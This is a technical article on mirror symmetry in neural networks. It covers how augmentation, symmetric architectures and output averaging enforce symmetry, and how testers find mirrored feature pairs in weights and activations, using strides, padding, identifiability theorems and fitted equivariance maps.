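| Method | Are the answers symmetric? | Does the network have mirrored features? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | not guaranteed | needs testing | more varied training data |
| Symmetric architecture | yes, by construction | yes, by construction | more computation in each layer |
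| Averaging the outputs | yes, by construction | needs testing | one run per transformation |

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned entirely by playing itself, used a single convolutional network to estimate both move probabilities and the chance of winning. The AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues reports that AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and also rotated or reflected positions at random during the search before passing them to the network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the program ran 1,600 simulated games before each move. The random rotations and reflections therefore spread any preference for one orientation over many evaluations, which works as a rough form of averaging. AlphaZero dropped both steps because chess and shogi don't have these symmetries.

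Newer systems differ in whether they augment their training data. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, apply one of the eight transformations at random to each training example for Othello and nine-by-nine Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) omits the eightfold augmentation on the grounds that training data are abundant. However, more data of the same kind won't necessarily make a network symmetric if the data favour some orientations.

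Little evidence isolates the effect of augmentation in games. Lees and Matiisen's Tablut program played better after they added random quarter-turn rotations. But they also doubled the number of rounds of past games kept for training at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the rotations alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, come closer to measuring the effect. They train language models on many games and change the way the game is written from one playing to the next. In tic-tac-toe, the changes affect the marks, the coordinates and the orientation of the board. Their argument for why this should help runs as follows. Take any policy π, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to moves. For each transformation g, make a new policy that transforms the board, consults π and transforms the answer back. When the training examples include all versions equally, each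 of these new policies has the same average loss as π. The loss is convex, so the average of the policies does at least as well as π, and that average is equivariant. (The argument assumes that the teacher whose moves the model imitates is itself equivariant.)

Training with augmentation always has an equivariant policy among its best solutions, but the network may not reach it. Li and colleagues tracked how much a model's average result varied with the way the game was written, scoring a loss as −1 and a win as +1. This variance is zero for an equivariant policy. In their model, it fell from 0.70 at training step 15 to 0.50 at step 30 and then stayed there. These are rough estimates from the training games, and they don't separate the effect of orientation from that of marks and coordinates. Still, they show that a model can remain far from invariant despite training on randomly varied versions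 of the game.

**Symmetric architecture.** A designer can instead tie the weights together so that the network has no choice. Carroll does this for the left-right flip by dividing the activations of every layer into two halves, A and B:

1. Copy the input into both halves.
2. At each layer, apply the layer's function f to (A, B) to get the new A.
3. Swap the halves, mirror both, apply the same f, and mirror the result to get the new B. In symbols, the new B is Pf(PB, PA).
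4. After the last layer, add the two halves.

Mirroring the input swaps halves A and B at every layer and mirrors each one. Adding the halves cancels the swap, so the output is mirrored too. Every feature in A has a mirrored counterpart in B, regardless of the training data. When the output consists of moves, the final step must also swap left and right directions.

*Reconfiguration of pivoting cube ensembles under local sensing constraints* (2025) uses a similar design outside board games, for groups of cubes that move by pivoting. The network's first layer applies a filter and its mirror image, producing two channels that swap when the arrangement of cubes is mirrored. The network then averages the channels and estimates the position's value from the result.

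Carroll tested the design on checkers, using nearly a million positions from 22,000 tournament games. The symmetric networks predicted the next move more accurately than ordinary convolutional networks with similar numbers of weights, and they overfitted slightly less. They also needed more computation, because each layer runs once for every transformation in the symmetry group.

But flipping an eight-by-eight checkers board left to right moves every dark square onto a light one, so the flip is not a symmetry of the board. Pieces stand only on dark squares, which means that no real position with pieces on it is the mirror image of another. The improvement therefore can't come from sharing knowledge between mirror-image positions. It more plausibly comes from small patterns. A flip followed by a shift of one column moves dark squares onto dark squares, and a convolutional network uses the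 same filters all over the board. A filter for a left-leaning pattern of pieces can therefore share its weights with a filter for the right-leaning version.

**Averaging.** The simplest method leaves the network f as it is and averages its outputs for the input and the mirrored input:

F(x) = ½(f(x) + f(Px)).

Mirroring x only swaps the two terms, so F(Px) = F(x). For move probabilities, the second term must be mirrored back before averaging, which gives ½(f(x) + Pf(Px)). Boige and colleagues use this averaging for Connect Four and seven-by-seven Hex, where each board has one symmetric counterpart. They explicitly distinguish it from the augmentation they use for Othello and Go, which doesn't enforce the symmetry.

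Averaging can also improve accuracy. If y is the correct value for both x and Px, then

½[(f(x) − y)² + (f(Px) − y)²] = (F(x) − y)² + ¼(f(x) − f(Px))².

The left side is the network's mean squared error on the pair, and the last term is the part that averaging removes. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the network gives 0.9 for one board and 0.1 for its mirror image. Averaging gives 0.5 for both and lowers the mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.25. It also hides that the network was almost right about one board and very wrong about the other.

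When a system averages f's outputs for an input and its mirror image, its answers to the two will match whatever features f contains, so the match is not evidence about those features. For example, suppose f has a single neuron that reads the left end of a row of four pixels, so that f(x) = ReLU(x1). The averaged output is ½(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x4)), which is the same for a row and its mirror image. But f has no neuron for the right end, and the ReLU(x4) term comes from running the left-end neuron on the flipped row.

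Averaging would also make the answers of an untrained network with random weights respect the symmetry. The two runs together form a symmetric system, equivalent to Carroll's design with halves that exchange no information until the last step, but the symmetry comes from running f twice, not from anything f has learned. Testing f itself requires switching off the averaging and comparing f(x) with f(Px) directly.

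## Looking for mirrored pairs in the weights

A tester has to look inside a network to find out whether it contains mirrored features. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and found that many of its neurons are transformed copies of one another, although nothing in the network's design forces it to learn rotated or flipped copies.

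Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers. For example, ten neurons detect curves, each at a different angle, and other families detect lines and edges. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts, for S-shaped curves and for a human next to an animal. This fits the photographs, in which edges occur at every angle, while dogs face left or right but are seldom upside down.

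Two neurons that look like copies may not be, so a tester can collect images that activate one, transform them and check whether the other responds. Olah and colleagues describe this test for the curve detectors, using rotation, and it works the same way for a flip. They also predicted that if the rotated families are real, a network forced to have rotated copies should learn similar families. They trained such a network, with half its neurons in sets of 16 rotated copies, and found counterparts of many InceptionV1 families, including the curve detectors.

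Some families are missing copies, and some neurons have slightly different connections from their counterparts. Finding the families took a lot of work because the researchers had to go through the neurons one by one.

### From two dog heads to one

The dog-head detectors in InceptionV1, mentioned earlier, are the clearest example of mirrored features at work. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Both then feed neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way.

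The network responds to how eyes, fur and a snout are arranged, not just to whether they are present. Some neurons detect a head with a neck, and they respond only when the head is on the correct side. When the pathways combine, the weights from the left-facing detectors extend from the centre in one direction and those from the right-facing detectors in the other, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

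The researchers inferred this account from reading the weights. They planned to test it by editing the weights but had not yet done so. They also note that parts of heads influence the later detectors through more direct routes, so the two pathways are not the whole explanation.

The weights in these circuits flip along with the features. If T turns each feature into its mirrored partner, the connection from feature a to feature b is roughly the mirror image of the connection from T(a) to T(b). For example, in the pair of detectors for a human beside an animal, human detectors excite each member on the side where the human should be and inhibit it on the other side. These sides are reversed in its partner.

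### What a symmetric layer looks like

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds the results. Each filter's sums form a map called a channel.

Take a row of four pixels and the filter (a, b, c). The filter fits in two positions, so its channel has two values:

u = (ax1 + bx2 + cx3, ax2 + bx3 + cx4).

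The flipped filter, (c, b, a), gives

v = (cx1 + bx2 + ax3, cx2 + bx3 + ax4).

If we flip the row to (x4, x3, x2, x1) and apply the original filter again, we get (ax4 + bx3 + cx2, ax3 + bx2 + cx1), which is v in reverse order. The flipped filter gives u in reverse order. So if a layer contains both filters, flipping the input mirrors each channel and swaps the two.

A filter that is its own mirror image doesn't need a mirrored partner. Dudar and Semenov (2018) prove in *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* that with the filter (a, b, a), flipping the input row only reverses the output channel.

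For a whole layer, the condition is

flip(ψ) = P₁ψP₀,

where ψ stands for all the layer's filters, P₀ is a permutation of the input channels and P₁ is a permutation of the output channels. In words, flipping every filter must have the same effect as reordering the channels. In the first layer of an image classifier, the input channels are colours, which a flip does not exchange, so P₀ changes nothing. Each first-layer filter must then be symmetric or have a twin. Twins also need the same bias, the constant that a layer adds to each sum.

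A filter in a later layer has a separate slice of weights for each input channel, which makes its twin harder to recognise. Suppose input channels L and R are a mirrored pair, and a filter applies slice k to L and slice m to R. Its twin must apply flip(m) to L and flip(k) to R. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build this pattern into a network that steers a walking robot using its depth camera. They prove that the pattern preserves the symmetry from layer to layer.

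The filter is its own twin if m = flip(k). The neurons that detect dog heads facing either way roughly follow this pattern. They read the left-facing detectors through one slice and the right-facing detectors through its mirror image. Neither slice has to be symmetric, so a tester who inspected them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the filter breaks the symmetry.

In a small tic-tac-toe network without convolutions, each first-layer neuron has one weight per square, so its weights can be written as a three-by-three grid. Its mirrored partner has the same grid with the left and right columns swapped.

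A network that contains only symmetric filters satisfies the condition, but each of its neurons responds equally to a pattern and its mirror image, so it could not build separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs. Dudar and Semenov tested this restriction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Left-right symmetric filters slightly raised test accuracy, from 68.9 to 69.7 percent, with about a third fewer weights. Requiring up-down symmetry as well lowered accuracy to 65.5 percent, and the most symmetric filters reached only 54.3 percent. They suggest that highly symmetric filters respond alike to edges in different orientations, so the network cannot detect how the edges in an image fit together.

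### Sums and differences

A mirrored pair can also take a form in which no feature has a visible twin. Let u and v be the values of two paired features, compared at mirrored positions, so that a flip turns (u, v) into (v, u). Define

s = u + v and d = u − v.

The flip leaves s unchanged and turns d into −d. Replacing u and v with s and d loses no information, because u = (s + d)/2 and v = (s − d)/2.

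Adding the mirrored filters (a, b, c) and (c, b, a) gives (a + c, 2b, a + c), which is symmetric. Subtracting the second from the first gives (a − c, 0, c − a), which is antisymmetric, meaning that flipping it changes the sign of every weight.

Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, build image classifiers from these two kinds of features. Their linear layers never mix the two, because an output that the flip should leave unchanged cannot depend on d, which changes sign, and an output that should change sign cannot depend on s, which stays the same.

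The saving is easy to see for one pair. Suppose the next layer computes u′ = Au + Bv and, by symmetry, v′ = Bu + Av. Adding and subtracting these gives

s′ = (A + B)s and d′ = (A − B)d.

The pair form takes four multiplications, and the new form takes two.

ReLU does not fit the new form, because flipping the sign of its input does not flip the sign of its output. ReLU(3) is 3, but ReLU(−3) is 0, not −3. Bökman and colleagues use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which has the same problem. At each nonlinear step, their networks therefore convert s and d back into a pair (up to a constant factor), apply GELU to each member, and convert the results back into s and d.

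It therefore makes most sense to look for twin neurons right at the nonlinear step. Elsewhere, a network could encode the same information in sums and differences, which a search for twins would miss.

The rewriting does not require finding pairs first. Suppose flipping the input multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix A. Flipping twice restores the input, so AA = I, and any matrix with this property has a basis of directions that it either leaves unchanged or reverses. A layer with p mirrored pairs and q neurons that are their own partners has p + q unchanged directions and p reversed ones.

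Requiring this structure reduced accuracy only slightly in large networks. On ImageNet, the largest ordinary vision transformer that Bökman and colleagues compared reached 84.6 percent accuracy, and the symmetric version reached 84.4 percent with about half the computation and half the weights. Smaller networks lost more accuracy. One small network without attention fell from 79.4 to 74.9 percent, possibly because it had too few weights left for a training recipe designed for the full-sized version. Each result comes from a single training run.

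### Does a symmetric network have to be built this way?

The earlier two-pixel network was an exception because it was invariant even though its only neuron had no partner. That neuron had no effect on the output. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one such dead neuron and one working neuron. The working neuron receives x1 + x2, and the dead one receives 2x1 + 3x2. Their output weights are −2 and 0 respectively, so the output is invariant although the dead neuron has no partner.

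This exception is fairly harmless, because setting the dead neuron's incoming weights to zero makes the layer symmetric without changing the output. Dead neurons can complicate a search for pairs, but they do not give the network another way to compute a symmetric answer.

Features that always occur in both orientations, such as "<" and ">" in the earlier example, are a more serious exception. Rewriting the weights cannot give symmetric layers to a network that recognises only one of the two shapes, because its outputs are not symmetric on other images. Bökman and Kahl think something similar may happen with real photographs. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and an elephant's skin texture often appears in several orientations in the same photograph. A network with a limited number of neurons might perform better by recognising more textures than by recognising each one in both orientations.

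They also give a small example in which requiring symmetric layers makes a network worse. The network must compute |x|, which stays the same when x changes sign. If x is the difference in brightness between the left and right halves of an image, mirroring the image changes the sign of x. A network with one hidden ReLU neuron can compute ReLU(x), which is right for positive x and gives 0 for negative x. Requiring that single neuron to respect the symmetry forces its output to be constant, which doubles the average error. With two neurons, the network can respect the symmetry and compute |x| exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

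**The theorem.** Shahverdi and colleagues prove that these are the only kinds of escape for a large class of networks: if a network is symmetric on every input, and an assumption about its weights holds, its layers are symmetric too. The idea is easiest to follow with one hidden layer. Let

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights and σ is the nonlinear function, and suppose that f(Px) = f(x) for every x. Replace W₁ with W₁P. The new network computes f(Px), which equals f(x), so two sets of weights compute the same function.

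Now assume that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they differ in the order of the hidden neurons. Then some permutation K satisfies

W₁P = KW₁ and W₂ = W₂K⁻¹.

The equation for W₁ means that mirroring every neuron's incoming weights is the same as reordering the neurons, so each neuron either is its own mirror image or has a mirror-image partner. The equation for W₂ means that the output gives partners equal weight. For deeper networks, the same argument applies layer by layer.

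This assumption, called identifiability, is that the function determines the weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering neurons. Which changes are harmless depends on σ. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor is also harmless. With tanh, an S-shaped function that satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so is flipping the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Dead or duplicate neurons would break identifiability, so the theorem requires it only of the smaller network left after removing them. Any nonzero incoming weights of a dead neuron must first be set to zero, as in the example.

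Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with tanh and several other activation functions. The theorem requires exact symmetry, but trained networks are only approximately symmetric. It also does not cover skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and are standard in modern networks. Nor does it determine whether training will produce pairs or self-mirrored neurons.

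**The case of ReLU.** ReLU networks are harder because two neurons can cancel out the nonlinearity:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

A network can use this identity to pass a linear function through a layer in many ways. For instance, four hidden neurons could receive 2x1 + x2, −2x1 − x2, x2 and −x2, with output weights ½, −½, ½ and −½. The output is then ½(2x1 + x2) + ½x2 = x1 + x2, which is mirror-invariant. All four neurons are active on some inputs and affect the output, but none has a mirrored partner. Two neurons that receive x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 could produce the same output, and each is its own mirror image.

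Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has identifiable weight settings, and that some of these remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change. But removing spare neurons is not enough to guarantee identifiability. They also construct networks in which no smaller version can compute the same function, yet the weights can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without affecting the output.

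The theorem applies to any symmetric ReLU network whose weights are identifiable. Some weight settings are identifiable, but symmetric weights are a special case, and those of a given network may not be. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether mirrored pairs form in ReLU networks.

### Matching filters with their mirror images

Bökman and Kahl give a reason to expect mirrored pairs in networks trained on mirror-symmetric data. If you copy a convolutional network before training, flip every filter in the copy, and train the copy on mirror images of the original's training images in the same order, the trained copy will still be the original with flipped filters, apart from complications with strides and padding. Because the data are mirror-symmetric, training was as likely to produce the copy as the original.

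Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained separately on the same data are nearly equivalent once their neurons are put in the right order. If so, the same should hold for the network and its flipped copy. Flipping the filters would then be nearly the same as reordering the channels, which is the condition for a symmetric layer.

This leads to a test:

1. Copy the trained network and flip every filter in the copy.
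2. Run both networks on the training images, and measure how similar each channel in one is to each channel in the same layer of the other.
3. Reorder the copy's channels to make matching channels as similar as possible.
4. Average the weights of the two networks, and measure the accuracy of the result.

If every filter is symmetric or has an exact twin, the reordered copy is identical to the original, and averaging the two changes nothing. Otherwise, averaging usually lowers the accuracy. Bökman and Kahl rescale the averaged channels before measuring this drop, because averaging two imperfectly matched channels makes their activations vary less. They then divide the drop by the mean accuracy of the network and its flipped copy.

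They also measure the network's invariance error, which is the size of the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, divided by the average size of the two outputs.

**VGG11 on CIFAR-10.** They trained 24 networks of each type, discarded failed runs and obtained these averages for VGG11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights:

| Training or design | Accuracy | Invariance error | Accuracy lost by averaging |
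|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored training images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored training images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and a penalty for unequal outputs | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Pairs built into every layer | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.1% |

The penalty applies only to the network's outputs, but it produced weights almost as well paired as those of the network with built-in pairs. In one of these networks, every first-layer filter was nearly symmetric or had a close twin. A network trained with mirrored images alone had a similar structure, but its twins were less alike.

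The 4.0 percent drop for augmentation alone is weaker evidence. Averaging two separately trained networks of the same type caused a 5.1 percent drop, so an augmented network resembled its own mirror image only somewhat more closely than it resembled a separately trained network.

The matching method makes some errors. In the network with built-in pairs, the correct pairs are known and the loss should be exactly zero. The method still missed some pairs, mainly because many filters were close to zero and therefore hard to tell apart. It also ignored mirrored pairs whose filters differ in scale, which ReLU would allow.

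**ResNet50 on ImageNet.** The differences are clearer for ResNet50, a deeper network with skip connections. The table includes two standard training recipes from the Torchvision library and four self-supervised methods, which train without labels, partly by making the network give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Accuracy lost by averaging |
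|---|---|---|---|
| Older Torchvision recipe | 76.1% | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| Newer Torchvision recipe | 80.3% | 0.28 | 5.5% |
| Older recipe and a penalty for unequal outputs | 75.4% | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Moco-v3 | 74.6% | 0.16 | 8.1% |
| BYOL | 70.4% | 0.29 | 11.8% |
| SimSiam | 68.3% | 0.17 | 12.1% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.17 | 16.6% |

For the two standard recipes, the losses are 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points. In earlier work, averaging two separately trained ResNet50s led to a loss of 20 points, so these networks are much closer to their own mirror images than to each other.

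Three of the four self-supervised networks had lower invariance errors than either standard network, but averaging reduced their accuracy far more. Either they produce similar outputs for mirror-image inputs without closely matched pairs, or the matching method failed to find the pairs. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a low invariance error doesn't reliably indicate pairs that this test can find.

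**Small networks on CIFAR-10.** Shahverdi and colleagues tested their theorem on much smaller networks, where they could isolate the choice of nonlinear function. They trained four-layer networks without convolutions to either classify or reproduce CIFAR-10 images. They included mirrored images throughout training and, in the second half, added a penalty for breaking the symmetry. The nonlinear function after the first layer was either tanh or GELU.

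With tanh, most of the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric or had a twin, which was sometimes the negative of the mirror image. The theorem predicts exactly these forms, because tanh allows a neuron to change sign. An antisymmetric filter such as (−1, 0, 1) can therefore be its own twin in a tanh network, whereas in a ReLU network it would need (1, 0, −1) as a separate twin.

With GELU, many filters instead had a negated copy that was not mirrored, especially in the network that reproduced images. Such copies let a layer bypass the nonlinearity, since GELU also satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Bypassing it is useful when the output should equal the input.

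To check this explanation, Shahverdi and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations for an input to the activations for its mirror image. In the GELU network that reproduces images, the map's typical error was 40 percent after the first nonlinear step but only 11 percent after the next linear layer, where the negated copies can cancel out. In the tanh version, the errors were 3 and 2 percent. A tester checking only the GELU network's first layer would have underestimated its symmetry.

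Pairs can also form between larger parts of a network. The researchers trained another image-reproducing network with eight attention heads, which are parallel units that each compute how much weight to give every part of the image. When they mirrored an image, most heads mirrored their attention patterns, but the first and fifth heads also swapped patterns. This is one example from one small network, but it suggests comparing heads as well as neurons.

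### Strides, padding and positions

Some design choices prevent exact pairing however the network is trained. The most common is the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. With a stride of 2, a filter one pixel wide on a row of six reads pixels 1, 3 and 5. After a flip, those positions hold the original pixels 6, 4 and 2. Because the layer now reads different pixels, reordering its channels cannot compensate.

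On a row of seven, it reads pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 before the flip and 7, 5, 3 and 1 after it, so the symmetry survives. The general condition, which Yu and colleagues use in their proof, is that the width of the input, including any padding, minus the width of the filter must be divisible by the stride. Their robot's camera images are 36 pixels wide. Its three convolutional layers have filters of width 8, 4 and 3 and strides of 4, 2 and 2, which satisfy the condition at every layer:

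| Input width | Filter width | Stride | Remaining width ÷ stride | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8 | 4 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 | 1 |

ResNet50 usually receives images 224 pixels wide and halves the width five times. The width is even before each halving, so the condition fails at all five steps. The condition holds for images 225 pixels wide. When Bökman and Kahl trained ResNet50 at this larger size with the penalty for unequal outputs, the invariance error fell from 0.07 to 0.002, and the accuracy lost by averaging fell from 0.5 percent to less than 0.01 percent. Most of the asymmetry that remained at the usual size therefore came from the stride.

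Without the penalty, the larger size lowered the invariance error from 0.23 to 0.16, but the loss from averaging rose from 3.8 to 5.6 percent. The two networks came from different training runs, which may explain part of the increase. Fixing the stride makes exact pairs possible but does not make the network learn them.

Flipping every filter in a network can reveal the problem. If the data are mirror-symmetric and the strides fit, accuracy should not change. Flipping lowered the older Torchvision network's accuracy from 76.1 to 74.6 percent, but accuracy stayed at 76.4 percent in the version trained on images 225 pixels wide.

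**Padding.** Many networks surround the input with zeros so that filters can cover its edges. If a filter of width 3 moves with a stride of 2 along a row of six pixels with a zero at each end, it reads (0, x1, x2), (x2, x3, x4) and (x4, x5, x6). It uses the zero on the left but never reaches the one on the right. On a row of seven pixels, it would use both.

This affects the weights. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) averaged all the filters in each layer, across input and output channels, into one mean filter. The mean filter was nearly symmetric in most layers of networks trained to classify photographs. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the symmetry dropped sharply at layers with a stride of 2. VGG networks avoid the problem because they reduce the width by taking the largest value in each block of pixels, and the blocks fit the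 width exactly.

The mean filter gives a quick first test for mirrored pairs. Reordering the channels does not affect an average over all of them, so a layer that satisfies flip(ψ) = P₁ψP₀ must have a mean filter equal to its own mirror image. An asymmetric mean filter rules out exact pairing, but a symmetric one does not prove it. For example, the filters (3, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) have the symmetric mean (1.5, 0, 1.5), but neither filter is symmetric and they are not mirror images of each other. Alsallakh and colleagues combine seven rotations and reflections into one score, whereas a test for mirrored pairs should use only the left-right flip.

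Fixing the padding can also make a network's answers more symmetric. Alsallakh and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Its labels for mirrored photographs matched the mirrored labels for the originals at 91.4 percent of pixels. After they retrained it with a method that avoids padding with zeros, agreement rose to 93.6 percent and accuracy hardly changed. Both versions had trained on randomly flipped images, so augmentation had not removed this source of asymmetry.

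**Positions.** Even if every convolutional layer is symmetric, the final layers can break the symmetry by treating left and right positions differently. Dudar and Semenov point out that this can happen when a network flattens its last maps into a list and gives each entry its own weight. If the network takes the average or maximum over each whole map, position no longer matters. A flip can still swap paired channels, so the final layer must give both channels in a pair the same weights.

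Vision transformers first cut an image into square patches, usually of a size that fits the width exactly, so flipping the image maps patches onto patches. Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so the network adds a position embedding, a list of learned numbers, to the features of each patch. For the network to be mirror-symmetric, these numbers must also follow a mirrored pattern. In the symmetric transformers of Bökman and colleagues, half of them are the same at mirrored positions and half are equal in size but opposite in sign. For a row of four patches, one number might take the values (3, 1, 1, 3) and another (2, 1, −1, −2).

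The position embeddings in an ordinary transformer can take any values. But according to a theorem by Shahverdi and colleagues, if an identifiable network respects the flip, its position embeddings must respect it too. Embeddings at mirrored positions can still differ, because the flip may also swap features or change their signs. A test that only subtracts one mirrored embedding from the other would therefore mistake some symmetric embeddings for asymmetric ones.

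## Measuring how activations change when the input is mirrored

Searching the weights for twin filters can miss a symmetry that a layer encodes in another form, such as sums and differences. A tester can avoid this by ignoring the weights and recording what a flip does to the activations. As before, a layer with activations h(x) is equivariant if a single matrix M satisfies

h(Px) = Mh(x) for every input x.

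Nobody needs to know M beforehand, because a tester can estimate it from examples:

1. Run the network on a set of images and on their mirror images, and record the layer's activations for both.
2. On some of the pairs, find the M that makes the total squared difference between h(Px) and Mh(x) as small as possible.
3. Use this M to predict h(Px) for the remaining pairs, and measure the error.
4. Measure the error of M = I on the same pairs. This control predicts that mirroring changes nothing.
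5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after shuffling the pairs, so that each image goes with the mirror image of a different one.

The map's score is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from always predicting the average mirrored activations. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that does only as well as predicting the average scores 0.

If M = I scores close to 1, the layer is nearly invariant. If M = I scores badly, and the fitted map scores close to 1 but the shuffled map does not, the layer is equivariant. If the fitted map does no better than the shuffled one, the test has detected neither invariance nor equivariance. Most real layers fall between these cases.

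### A layer with two neurons

Suppose a layer reads a row of four pixels with two neurons, u = ReLU(x1 − x2) and v = ReLU(x4 − x3). Each responds when its end of the row is brighter than the pixel next to it, so they form a mirrored pair. Three rows give these activations:

| Row | (u, v) for the row | (u, v) for its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 4, 0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
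| (4, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

Fit M to the first two rows and keep the third for testing. Only one matrix turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and (0, 2) into (2, 0):

```
M  =  0 1
      1 0
```

It swaps the two activations, so it correctly predicts (0, 3) for the third row. M = I predicts (3, 0), with a squared error of 18.

For the shuffled control, pair (3, 1) with (2, 0) and (0, 2) with (1, 3). A matrix can fit these wrong pairs perfectly too:

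```
 0.5  0.5
-0.5  1.5
```

But for the third row it predicts (1.5, −1.5), with a squared error of 22.5. A perfect fit to the training pairs therefore doesn't show that M works on other inputs, especially in a layer with thousands of neurons and few images. Another check is to apply M twice, which should leave real activations unchanged. The swap passes this check, but the shuffled matrix fails.

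With the neurons ReLU(x1 + x4) and ReLU(x2 + x3), M = I would fit exactly. With ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2), no map would work, because the mirrored activations depend on pixels 3 and 4, which are not inputs to either neuron.

A poor fit doesn't prove that the information is missing, though. Suppose the activations are x1 and x4², and pixels are never negative. Flipping the row gives x4 and x1², which can be calculated from the original activations with a square root and a square, but not with a matrix. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, built a similar case for rotated images by squaring some of the features. Although the features were exactly equivariant, the fitted maps left errors of around 0.7. For comparison, the most flexible map had an error of about 1 on shuffled pairs.

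A good fit can also be trivial, since the raw pixels of an image fit perfectly with M = P. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that some map must exist for any layer from which the image can be reconstructed, so the question is whether a simple map works for all images. If the test images are nearly symmetric, x and Px are almost the same input, and every layer will look invariant.

### Fitted maps in an image classifier

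Lenc and Vedaldi developed this approach and first tried it on HOG, an older hand-designed description of images that counts the edge directions in small cells. The correct map for HOG is known, because a flip or a half turn only rearranges the counts. But even for a block of five by five cells, M had about a million entries, and ordinary least squares with 1,000 training images overfitted badly and failed to find the exact map for a half turn. A method that allowed only five nonzero entries in each row of M found it with zero error. A bad score can therefore result from the fitting method, even when an exact map exists.

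They then used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose neurons each take input from the whole previous layer. To keep M small, they restricted it to moving each activation to its mirrored position and then mixing the channels with the same small filter at every position. They fitted M to each layer's weighted sums before ReLU because fitting it after ReLU was harder.

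Their main score was the network's classification error. They gave AlexNet a flipped image, used M to undo the flip at one layer, and passed the result to the remaining layers. On unflipped images, the network made 43 percent errors. On flipped ones, it made these:

| Layer where M undoes the flip | Left-right flip | Up-down flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 75% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
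| 3 | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 44% | 48% |
| 5 | 44% | 51% |

The up-down results are good evidence of equivariance. On images not used to fit it, the map recovers all of the performance lost to flipping at layer 1 and three quarters of it at layer 5. Left-right flips lowered performance by only one percentage point, so there was almost nothing for a map to recover. The network's answers were already nearly symmetric, but this score can't show whether that is because its features are invariant or because they come in mirrored pairs.

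Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the channels for which M could just copy the same channel. They replaced as many of M's rows as they could with rows that do this, as long as performance fell by no more than 5 percent. In layers 1 to 5, they could replace the rows for 54, 51, 62, 89 and 99.6 percent of the channels for left-right flips, and 55, 18, 34, 32 and 18 percent for up-down flips.

The map has already moved the activations to their mirrored positions, so a channel can pass because it is its own mirrored partner. Since the criterion is again classification, a channel can also pass because later layers treat it and a separate partner alike, as InceptionV1 roughly does with its two kinds of dog head. The 99.6 percent may therefore include many channels that have a separate partner.

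How the map is fitted can change the test's result. For up-down flips from layer 3 onwards, maps fitted to reproduce the activations had smaller activation errors, but maps fitted to the labels gave much better classification. A map can reproduce most features accurately but still miss the ones that matter for the label.

### Measures that don't require fitting a map

Later measures correct particular weaknesses of this approach, but their published tests used rotations, shifts and changes of size rather than flips:

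| Measure | What it improves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lie derivative | needs no fitted map | flips, and unexpected changes in the features |
| SEIS | separates moved information from lost information | channels that exchange roles |
| Mutual information | allows any reversible change | everything, if each activation list is unique |
| CKA | works on large layers of real networks | pairs of unequal scale, and small losses |

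Gruver and colleagues proposed the Lie derivative as a measure in 2023. It compares how the features change under a tiny transformation of the input with how the tester expects them to change. Rotations and shifts can be arbitrarily small, but an image is either mirrored or not, so the method can't test flips.

The measurement also depends on the tester being right about how the features should change. Schlesinger and colleagues report that users normally assume the features either stay the same or only move in space. They tested the measurement with rotations on networks that process sets of points. It gave the worst error, 1.00, to a network that is equivariant by construction, and the best, 0.25, to an untrained network, whose output barely depended on its input.

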